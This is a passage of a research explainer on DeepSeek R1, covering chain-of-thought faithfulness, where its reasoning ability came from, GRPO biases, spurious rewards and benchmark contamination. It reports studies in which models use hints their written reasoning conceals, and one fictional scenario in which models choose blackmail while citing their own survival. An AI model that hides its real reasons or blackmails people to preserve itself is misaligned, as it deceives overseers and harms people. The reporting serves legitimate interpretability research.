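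In Young's test, R1 scored 74.8%. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference from Anthropic's 39%: more explicit hints, possible changes to the hosted copy of R1, and a judge that used a broader definition of acknowledgment. A different marking method, which searched for keywords before asking a panel of models, gave R1 94.8% on the same runs. A faithfulness score therefore means little without knowing how the hints were worded and which marking method was used.

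The kind of hint also mattered across the 12 models:

| What the prompt claimed | Acknowledged in the chain |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question listed this answer as the key | 69.9% |
| The grading program expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

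Some newer models did better than R1. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 89.9% and gpt-oss-120b 84.9%, while ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash scored 39.7%. Model size explained little of the variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B, scored 81.0% and 56.3%.

The chain still reveals much more than the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which these models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the chain but not in the answer. In 11.8% they appeared in neither.

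### When a chain leaves out the hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint may only make a chain incomplete. The chain could still contain reasoning that led to the answer. To test this, they gave models the original question without the hint, together with a chain written while the hint was present. Any increase in the hinted answer's probability must then come through the chain:

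indirect effect = p(hinted answer, with the hinted chain) − p(hinted answer, with the normal chain).

If the probability of the hinted answer rises from 10% to 40%, the chain accounts for 30 percentage points of the hint's influence. In small Llama and Gemma models, chains that did not acknowledge the professor still raised the probability of the professor's answer. Results for the reasoning model Qwen3-32B were less consistent, and with the answer-key tags its chains made the hinted answer less likely. The automatic judge detected only 31% of acknowledgments, so some chains it marked as not acknowledging the hint may have done so.

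Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, avoided that problem by picking the chains by hand. They found 40 MMLU problems on which a professor's opinion misled the 14-billion-parameter distilled R1, and for each problem chose one chain that never mentioned the professor. They cut each chain after every sentence in turn, added the part before the cut to the question without the professor's opinion, and had the model finish the chain 100 times from each cut.

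The more of the chain researchers kept, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, even though these chains didn't mention the hint that had influenced them. The bias usually built up gradually rather than coming from a single sentence. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

### Tracing information from the chain to the answer

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of three distilled R1 models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. They first switched off the reasoning by filling in the chain with a statement that the model had finished thinking. The distilled models were about 10% more accurate on MATH-500 with their reasoning than without it, and the full R1 was about 5% more accurate.

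The researchers then examined attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on when it computes the next one. As the model wrote the answer, some heads in the middle layers followed the reasoning chain from its beginning, often stopping near a "wait" or "alternatively".

One of these heads helped explain a mistake by the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The correct simplified expression was 6r² − 4r − 24, but the model dropped the −24 because it had written in its chain, without justification, that "C is 0". As the model wrote this, the head gave strong weight to an earlier remark that the r³ term was zero and could be ignored. The model had apparently mixed up the two terms.

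A head can give weight to a token that makes no difference to the output, so the researchers also used activation patching, which changes the activations directly. It works like this:

1. Choose two questions with different answers, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon does.
2. Have the model write a chain and an answer for each, then adjust the two texts so that they have the same length and state their conclusions in the same words.
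3. Run the model on the pentagon text and save its activations.
4. Run it on the hexagon text, but replace the activations at one token in one layer with the saved ones.
5. Measure how far the model's preference moves from "6" towards "5", and repeat for other tokens and layers.

Let d be the model's preference for "5" over "6", measured as the difference between their logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities). A normalised score is

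(d after patching − d for the hexagon) / (d for the pentagon − d for the hexagon).

If d is 4 for the pentagon, −4 for the hexagon and 0 after patching, the score is 0.5 and the model prefers neither answer. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the patched model prefers "5" as strongly as it did for the pentagon.

Patching the activations at the number in the chain's conclusion gave scores of up to about 0.5, so changing this one token's activations could move the model roughly halfway to the other answer. The effect faded in the later layers, at about the depth where patching the last few tokens before the answer began to have an effect. This suggests that the middle layers copy the number from the chain to the answer.

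This is good evidence that the distilled models use the conclusion of their chains of thought. But the patched token already stated the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the earlier steps produced that conclusion.

### Resampling single sentences

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested the earlier steps. They took 20 chains that the 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 had written for ten difficult maths problems. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it, writing a replacement each time, and 100 times from just after it. They kept only the replacements whose meaning differed from the original sentence, then compared the two distributions of final answers using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical.

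Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work changed the answers more than sentences that did calculations. When the researchers instead interrupted the reasoning and forced an immediate answer, calculations had the largest effect. This is probably because a plan largely determines which calculations follow, so resampling one calculation rarely changes much. The ranking of sentence types is tentative because it is based on only ten problems.

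Macar and colleagues used a similar method on the full R1-0528 and three other models. In their fictional scenario, a model has the chance to blackmail someone, and its written reasoning sometimes includes sentences about its own survival. When the researchers resampled the reasoning until it no longer mentioned survival anywhere, the model's decisions hardly changed. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. R1 can therefore write a reason for an action that has little to do with why it acts.

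### Steering

Researchers can also change a model's activations while it writes. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, looked for a pattern of activations that goes with backtracking, when a model abandons one approach and tries another. GPT-4o labelled the backtracking passages in chains from three distilled R1 models. The researchers then computed

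steering vector = average activation around backtracking − average activation over all the chains.

On 50 new tasks, adding this vector to the activations made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. Similar vectors changed how often the models expressed uncertainty and tested examples. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that a vector computed from a base model can also trigger backtracking in the reasoning model trained from it.

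*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-32B, Olmo 3 32B and the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1, and linked their backtracking to confidence. In about 87% of chains, the model proposed only one answer, though it usually stated that answer several times. The researchers asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9 after each statement of an answer, and computed a vector from the difference between high and low ratings.

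Pushing the models towards high confidence partway through their reasoning shortened the response by about 1,300 tokens and removed about four restatements of the answer. Pushing them towards low confidence added about 2,500 tokens. Neither changed accuracy much. Whether these models recheck an answer therefore depends partly on something like an internal measure of confidence, but much of the rechecking doesn't affect the result.

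In April 2025, Goodfire steered the full R1 using features from its sparse autoencoders. Strengthening a "division" feature changed the operation R1 carried out when asked for 1024 times 2. Steering with an "answer quickly" feature shortened R1's reasoning about the meaning of life.

Steering failed if it began at the first token of the chain and worked only if it began after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English chains begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt. When Goodfire strengthened some features too much, R1 returned to its original behaviour before its output became incoherent. Goodfire had not studied either effect systematically.

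### Easy questions, hard questions and the full R1

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence about the full model in *Reasoning Theater*, a study of R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through its chain of thought. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same part of the chain and report whether the text had indicated an answer yet.

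On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe could predict R1's final answer from near the beginning of the chain, well before Gemini could find it in the text. Cutting the chain short and making R1 answer immediately gave a similar result, so R1 could already use that information. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, the probe and Gemini both started near chance and improved together. Their rates of improvement differed by an average of 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227.

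R1 therefore seems to reach many easy answers before it writes most of the chain, but to need the chain for hard ones. Stopping once the probe's confidence was high cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that in several families of reasoning models, the answer often becomes stable in a single step, long before the chain ends. Stopping at that step shortened chains by up to 55%.

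Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, reached a similar conclusion by inserting an error into a correct chain and making the model continue from there. Google's Gemma-2-9B gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. The 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 went wrong less often, and its error rate depended less on difficulty, because it tended to recover from the errors. A model that corrects a planted error is still reading its chain, so a low error rate doesn't prove that the chain is irrelevant. Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten insertions change a model's decisions less than sentences the model generates itself.

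Boppana and colleagues compared the full R1 with its distilled versions on MMLU. The probe predicted the full model's answers early in the chain, but for the versions with 7 to 32 billion parameters it improved only late. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that switching off the reasoning reduced the distilled models' accuracy more than the full model's. Experiments on small models therefore probably overestimate how much the full R1 depends on its chain for easy questions.

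On hard questions, the finding that the written reasoning affects the answer probably carries over from the distilled models to the full R1. The specific attention heads, layers and steering vectors don't carry over, because the distilled models are different networks. Zhang and colleagues patched only distilled models and warn that their results may not hold for the full R1.

### The dispute over calling it "thinking"

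Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed DeepSeek's R1 paper for *Nature*, thinks researchers should stop describing these chains as thoughts. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, he points out that DeepSeek's training rewarded every token in a successful attempt, including those in dead ends. He finds it strange to train a model this way and then "delude yourself that it learned something about the process."

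In *Position* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues support this with experiments in which they trained small models on mazes, the correct paths and step-by-step records of how a standard search algorithm found those paths. For some models, they swapped the records so that each maze had the record for a different one. These models solved new mazes about as well as models trained on the correct records, or better. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes a version with 50,000 mazes and the search steps written in English.

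The maze results show that intermediate text can help a model without being a valid derivation of the answer, but they don't show that the text has no effect. In the distilled R1 models, changing a sentence of the chain or the activations at a single token changed the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues accept research on how the tokens help the model, such as Bogdan and colleagues' work, but they object to users treating the chain as an explanation. In one of their studies, people who saw a chain or a summary of it were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw only the answer.

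The two sides disagree more directly about phrases such as "aha" and "wait". Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no internal state that could suddenly change when it writes "aha". Boppana and colleagues found that realisations and backtracking appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot. This makes it less likely that the model is only imitating human phrasing, but the researchers got inconsistent results on whether the words and the shifts happened at the same point in the chain.

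*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) proposes a stricter test. Changing a relevant step should change the answer while the amount of computation stays the same, and adding text without that content should not have the same effect. The model should also not settle on its answer before the chain reaches it. Zhang and colleagues kept the amount of computation fixed in their patching, but didn't try irrelevant text of the same length. R1 fails the last condition on easy questions but comes much closer to meeting it on hard ones.

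## Where did R1's reasoning ability come from?

Before DeepSeek trained it to reason, R1's base model, V3-Base, could solve some competition problems and sometimes checked its own work. Reinforcement learning led the model to do both far more often. Researchers still disagree about whether such training can also give a model abilities that its base model lacked.

The answer matters to anyone who wants to copy DeepSeek's method. If reinforcement learning creates the ability, the method should work on most base models. If it mainly brings out an ability the base model already has, the result depends heavily on that model's training data, which DeepSeek has not released.

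### DeepSeek's claim

DeepSeek's evidence comes from R1-Zero, the experimental model it made by training V3-Base with reinforcement learning alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model naturally learned to reflect on its reasoning, verify it and try alternative methods, without being shown worked examples.

In the best-known example, the "aha moment", the model was partway through training and solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. DeepSeek also saw a sudden rise in the model's use of the word "wait" during training. The revised version of the paper gives R1-Zero's final AIME score as 77.9%, instead of 71.0% in the January 2025 version.

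Replications have since confirmed that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a base model's reasoning without worked examples. The claim that self-checking emerged from this training has held up less well.

### The replications

Outsiders could not repeat the R1-Zero run itself. The January paper left out the training data, the code and most of the settings, and few groups could afford to train such a large model. The revised paper gives many of the missing settings. At each step, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Training lasted 10,400 steps, and both accuracy and answer length jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length to 65,536 tokens.

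DeepSeek had also tried the method on a much smaller base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and reported 47.0% on AIME 2024. This gave other groups a score to aim for.

| Project | Starting model | Training problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Small Qwen2.5 models | Countdown number puzzles and multiplication | A 3-billion-parameter model learned to check and retry |
| Open-R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths problems with solutions written by R1 | A counterpart to DeepSeek's 7B distilled model |
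| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5, up to 32B | About 129,000 maths and reasoning problems | 48.1% on AIME 2024 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Ten models, including Llama and Mistral | School and competition maths (GSM8K and MATH) | Higher accuracy for most models |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | About 17,000 maths problems | 50% on AIME 2024 |

TinyZero, by Jiayi Pan and colleagues, appeared within days of R1 and tested the method on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to propose a combination, check it and try another, for under $30 in computing costs. A model with half a billion parameters did not learn this. The project showed that the method could work cheaply on a narrow task where checking an attempt takes one line of arithmetic.

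Hugging Face's Open-R1 project began by rebuilding the distillation data that DeepSeek had kept private. Its best-known product is a set of 220,000 maths problems with solutions written by R1. A model trained on these solutions can learn self-checking by imitation, so its success doesn't show that reinforcement learning produces the behaviour.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest early match to DeepSeek's Qwen run. The team released their code, data and weights. They used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, and rewarded only correct answers. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model for 1,100 steps on the full set of problems, then for 100 more on about 13,000 that it had solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts. The model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 and 55.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47.0% and 55.0% for DeepSeek's Qwen run.

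Hu and colleagues emphasise that they needed only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek, but each of their steps used 8,192 answers, compared with 512 in R1-Zero's training. If DeepSeek also used 512 per step for its Qwen run, the replication processed more answers in total.

DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, suggests how much the published recipe had left out. Standard GRPO brought Qwen2.5-32B to only 30% on AIME 2024, 17 points below DeepSeek's result. The team reached 50% with four changes, including skipping questions that the model always or never solved and reducing the penalty for answers cut off at the length limit. DeepSeek may have used different fixes.

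Other details don't transfer from one project to another. DeepSeek applied a small penalty (the KL penalty) when the model moved too far from an earlier copy of itself. Hu and colleagues got better results without it, but when Ant Group's researchers removed the penalty while training a model with 104 billion parameters, the training collapsed.

That finding comes from *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The team also trained a base model with a trillion parameters, which scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 after the first stage of reinforcement learning, compared with 71.2% for the smaller model. The larger model's chains of thought contained self-checking and numbered steps that nobody had explicitly rewarded. This is strong evidence that the method works on a large model from outside the Qwen family, but weaker evidence about where self-checking comes from, because a base model from 2026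 was probably trained on a lot of text generated by earlier reasoning models.

### Self-reflection in V3-Base

Researchers had noticed that Qwen models wrote phrases such as "check again" before any reinforcement learning, but it was unclear whether V3-Base did the same. To find out, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran V3-Base on the team's own servers and gave it 500 competition-style questions from the MATH collection.

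They first had to get V3-Base to answer questions. When the prompt contained only the question, it answered less often than any of the five other base models they tested, and tended to continue the text instead. DeepSeek's R1-Zero prompt worked better. It describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons about a question and then answers it.

The researchers then looked for self-reflection by searching for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", and by asking GPT-4o-mini to judge each answer. Both methods produced false positives. The phrase search flagged a solution that used the words "check again" but only tried one value after another, and GPT-4o-mini flagged an ordinary search through multiples of 4. The researchers therefore combined the two methods and counted a question if at least one of its eight answers contained self-reflection.

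V3-Base's answers to a fair number of the questions contained self-reflection. An answer about Pascal's triangle included "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Another included "Aha!" and then switched to a different approach.

Self-checking therefore didn't first appear during R1-Zero's training. V3-Base could have learned it from people working through problems online, or from other models, since DeepSeek later acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. The experiment doesn't show that V3-Base checked its work often or well, because it counted any question where at least one answer in eight was reflective.

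Liu and colleagues also ran R1-Zero on the same questions. It reflected more often than V3-Base and correctly answered most of the questions that V3-Base had got wrong. Its answers were also much longer:

| Average length in characters | V3-Base | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 |

To see whether reflection helped, they sampled 100 answers to each question on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once. On nearly half of these questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without it. Reflection could still have helped during training by leading the model to solutions it would otherwise have missed.

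### Two biases in GRPO

Liu and colleagues found that GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1-Zero, could itself lengthen the model's answers. Many readers had taken the growing answers as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer.

For each question, GRPO has the model write a group of G answers. Each answer i gets a reward R_i, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes each answer's "advantage" over the group average:

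A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R).

Right answers have a positive advantage and wrong answers a negative one. Training changes the weights to increase

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t min[ρ_it A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i].

Here |o_i| is the number of tokens in answer i, and ρ_it is the new probability of the answer's t-th token divided by the old probability. Once a token's probability has moved in the favoured direction by more than the fraction ε, often 0.2, the clip removes the incentive to move it further. This version leaves out the KL penalty.

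At the start of an update, the new and old probabilities are equal, so every ρ is 1 and the clip has no effect. The training signal for each token is then proportional to

A_i / |o_i|.

Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1. If one is 100 tokens long, each of its tokens gets a penalty of 0.01. If the other is 1,000 tokens long, each of its tokens gets a penalty of only 0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. Among right answers, it favors short ones, because each token in a short answer gets a larger reward.

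The standard formula for this kind of training doesn't divide by the answer's length. It takes the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and multiplies it by the difference between the answer's reward and the average reward. Because answers vary in length, dividing by length changes how much each one counts.

The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If the model gets 8 of 16 attempts right, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If it gets 15 right, the standard deviation is only 0.24:

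| Right answers out of 16 | Right answer, before dividing | Wrong answer, before dividing | Right answer, after dividing | Wrong answer, after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.06 | −0.94 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

The division doubles the signal from the medium question, but roughly quadruples it for the easy one and for a very hard question that the model solves once in 16 attempts. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

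### The proposed correction

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". In the code, they replaced the length of each answer with a fixed number, such as the maximum answer length.

They compared ordinary GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with each. Answers got longer at first with both methods. With ordinary GRPO, they kept getting longer even after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO kept their length under control. Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter wrong answers on the test questions, with about the same accuracy.

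They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight A100 processors. It answered 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions correctly (43.3%), which they described as a record for a model of that size trained this way. Its average across five maths tests was 51.4%. The starting model averaged 26.5% with its usual prompt but 38.2% when given only the question, so about half of the apparent gain disappears if the starting model gets its best prompt.

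Five popular open-source implementations of PPO, including the one in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, had the same length bias as GRPO. They divided by answer length, although the published PPO formula doesn't. Answers in those replications may therefore have grown longer partly because of the code. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and doesn't divide by length, but the training code isn't public, so nobody outside DeepSeek can be sure whether the bias affected R1-Zero.

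Tang and colleagues began without dividing by length, to encourage long answers, but the answers became far too long, so they later put the division back. This may be compatible with the earlier result, because the division favours short right answers as well as long wrong ones, and its overall effect probably depends on how often the model is right.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

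A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has some ability to solve it, even though an ordinary test would probably score it as a failure. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to look for such hidden abilities. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

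and the score on a test is the average over its problems.

Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, chance per attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Problem B, chance per attempt | 5% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 17.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@64 | 98% | 50% |

The trained model is much better at problem A, so it wins easily when each model gets one attempt. But it never solves problem B, so its score can't rise above 50%. Within 64 attempts, the base model almost always solves A and has a 96% chance (1 − 0.95^64) of solving B. In this example, the base model is already ahead when each model gets five attempts.

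Yue and colleagues found this pattern on many tests when they compared Qwen and Llama models with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, including models from SimpleRL-Zoo and DAPO. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models scored higher once k reached the tens or hundreds. On a science and maths test called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Programming and visual maths problems gave similar results.

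During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose the ability to find some others.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a math problem may hit the right number by accident. To check for this, the researchers read the chains of thought for 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one chain was valid. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

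They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. They checked only two AIME problems, so this adds little to the pass@k results.

By contrast, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 beat its base model at every tested number of attempts per problem (k), which suggests that it learned methods from R1 that the base model didn't have. The original R1 also learned from written solutions, but its own earlier versions wrote most of them, and these may have added fewer new methods than a stronger teacher's solutions would have.

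### Replies and longer training

How much the result matters depends partly on what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program picking tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof, but they argue that their base models succeeded within a practical number of attempts, between 128 and 1,024. However, someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of those attempts is right. For that person, raising the success rate from 1% to 80% is a large improvement, even if it adds no new ability by the researchers' definition.

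Crossing pass@k curves also don't prove that training destroyed an ability. If the trained model in the example solved problem B once in a thousand attempts, it would have only a 6% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries, so a test of that size would usually record only failures.

A stronger reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of maths, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts. These gains were larger where the starting model was weak, and on some mathematics tests the training added little when the models were allowed many attempts per problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026)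 argues that presenting training material in a planned order, or curriculum, can also give a model abilities that its base model lacks.

Tang and colleagues think both sides are partly right. They describe an early "discovery" phase in which their trillion-parameter model became able to solve more problems, followed by a long "sharpening" phase in which it came to solve them more reliably. If this is typical, a study's conclusion could depend on which part of training it examined.

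These results make it unlikely that the base model sets a fixed ceiling, but they don't show how much R1-Zero gained beyond what its base model, V3-Base, could already do. Yue and colleagues didn't compare the two, although DeepSeek has published both sets of weights. The most direct test of the dispute for R1 would be to compare them at high k on fresh problems.

### Random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, a poor reward might sometimes work almost as well as a good one. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and five different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

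| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, as rewards were random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave each answer a 50% chance of earning a point regardless of its content, yet Qwen's score rose nearly three quarters as much as with correct rewards. The same random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Correct rewards also had a clearer advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the original training of all these models. On that test, the weaker rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

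Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing use of code. Before this training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and predicted the code's output, although it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for answers in ordinary language. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to over 95%. Across the rewards tested, more than half of the improvement came from questions on which the model switched from language to code.

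The researchers tested this explanation by making Qwen begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python," which raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points, because Llama had no useful habit of reasoning in code to bring out. Correct rewards had a different effect on Qwen, making code more common at first and then less common as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. The model therefore does seem to have learned something from correct rewards.

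### How can a random reward do anything?

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards should push each kind of answer up as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect that random rewards still have to clipping. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping removes the incentive to go further, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Clipping therefore tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most, which for Qwen2.5-Math is writing code. When they turned clipping off, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

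Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They found that clipping made models more confident, but that confidence alone didn't make them more accurate. In their account, a strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards have fewer chances to reinforce mistakes. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the difference between Qwen and Llama and attributes it to contamination of Qwen's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

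In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found problems with all three explanations. They tested the fully open model OLMo-2 on maths problems that a program had generated, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. They compared a checkpoint from the end of its main training with one from slightly later, after it had begun training on a smaller selection of high-quality, task-focused text. Both checkpoints then trained on the same answers with the same random rewards.

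The earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average from answers it had written itself and 2.9 from answers the later one had written. The later checkpoint gained 4.5 and 13.7 points from the same two sets. Both checkpoints used the same answers, so answer quality can't explain the difference between them, and the starting model itself must matter.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the maths questions with random tokens. One OLMo-2 checkpoint's score still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Without that instruction, its score never rose above 23%. The instruction seems to have been enough to bring out useful behaviour that random rewards could then reinforce.

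However, the 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, and picking the best run requires knowing the right answers. Average gains are a fairer measure of the effect of random rewards, and they were often small.

Clipping probably had little to do with R1's improvement, even if it explains Qwen's. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, so a token's probability could grow elevenfold before the clip applied. R1 also received correct rewards for its maths and programming problems.

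### Why replications on Qwen can mislead

Qwen2.5 was a natural choice for replicating R1-Zero because it came in many sizes and learned quickly. But Liu and colleagues found that its base models, unusually, answered every question even without a prompt format, and they suspect that Alibaba had trained them on questions joined to their answers. If so, the base models had already been through something close to supervised fine-tuning, and projects that started from them weren't testing the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

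The prompt can also make the starting score look too low. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five maths tests when given only the question, and 0.0% with the R1-Zero prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, about as much as training with random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results, and argue that a trained model should at least beat its starting model when the starting model has a few worked examples in its prompt.

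A training method that works on Qwen may not help other models. Shao and colleagues found that two published methods, training on a single problem and rewarding the model for agreeing with its own majority answer, worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on Llama and OLMo. SimpleRL-Zoo is more informative than most replications because it covered several model families. It found that answers could get longer without any increase in self-checking, and that some small models outside the Qwen family began to check their work.

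Liu and colleagues tested the effect of earlier training more directly, using Llama-3.2-3B. They applied the same reinforcement learning to the original model and to two copies with extra maths training, and averaged each model's scores on five tests.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| With extra maths text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| With extra maths text, then questions joined to answers | 0.1% | 20.7% |

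The last copy had the lowest score before reinforcement learning and the highest afterwards. Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern in two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on generated arithmetic problems. After training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. A base model's score therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it will gain from R1-style training. A group that applies DeepSeek's recipe to a different base model may get a much weaker result even if it gets every setting right.

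## Do developers' scores hold up on questions the model has not seen?

Outsiders who rerun a developer's own tests usually get similar scores, at least in science and mathematics. But a model that trained on the test questions will score well whoever runs the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, is the best-documented case of a model that looked weaker on other tests. NIST puts it about two months behind the leading closed models (those with private weights) on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, and about eight months behind on a set chosen by NIST's AI center, CAISI, which included unpublished questions. Training on the published questions may explain some of that difference, but nobody has shown how much.

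### How contamination raises a score

Benchmark questions appear widely on the public web, often with their solutions, and developers collect training text from the web in bulk. Developers can therefore train a model on benchmark questions without meaning to, which is called contamination.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions unaided, and has memorised a random fifth of them, which it now gets right 95% of the time. Its score is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%, or 7 points too high. In general, the score rises by

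c × (m − p),

where c is the share of questions the model has memorised, m is its accuracy on those questions, and p is what its accuracy would have been without memorisation. The same amount of memorisation adds 15 points for a model that would otherwise score 20%, but only 1 point for a model that would otherwise score 90%. Contamination can therefore make a weak model look closer to a strong one even if both have memorised the same questions.

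Outsiders can't search DeepSeek's or Alibaba's private training text for test questions, and the weights don't contain a readable copy of that text. DeepSeek has described removing texts that overlap with test questions, but outsiders can't check how well this worked. They have to look in the model's answers for signs that it saw the questions in training, and every method they use can produce false positives.

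### Finishing a half-shown question

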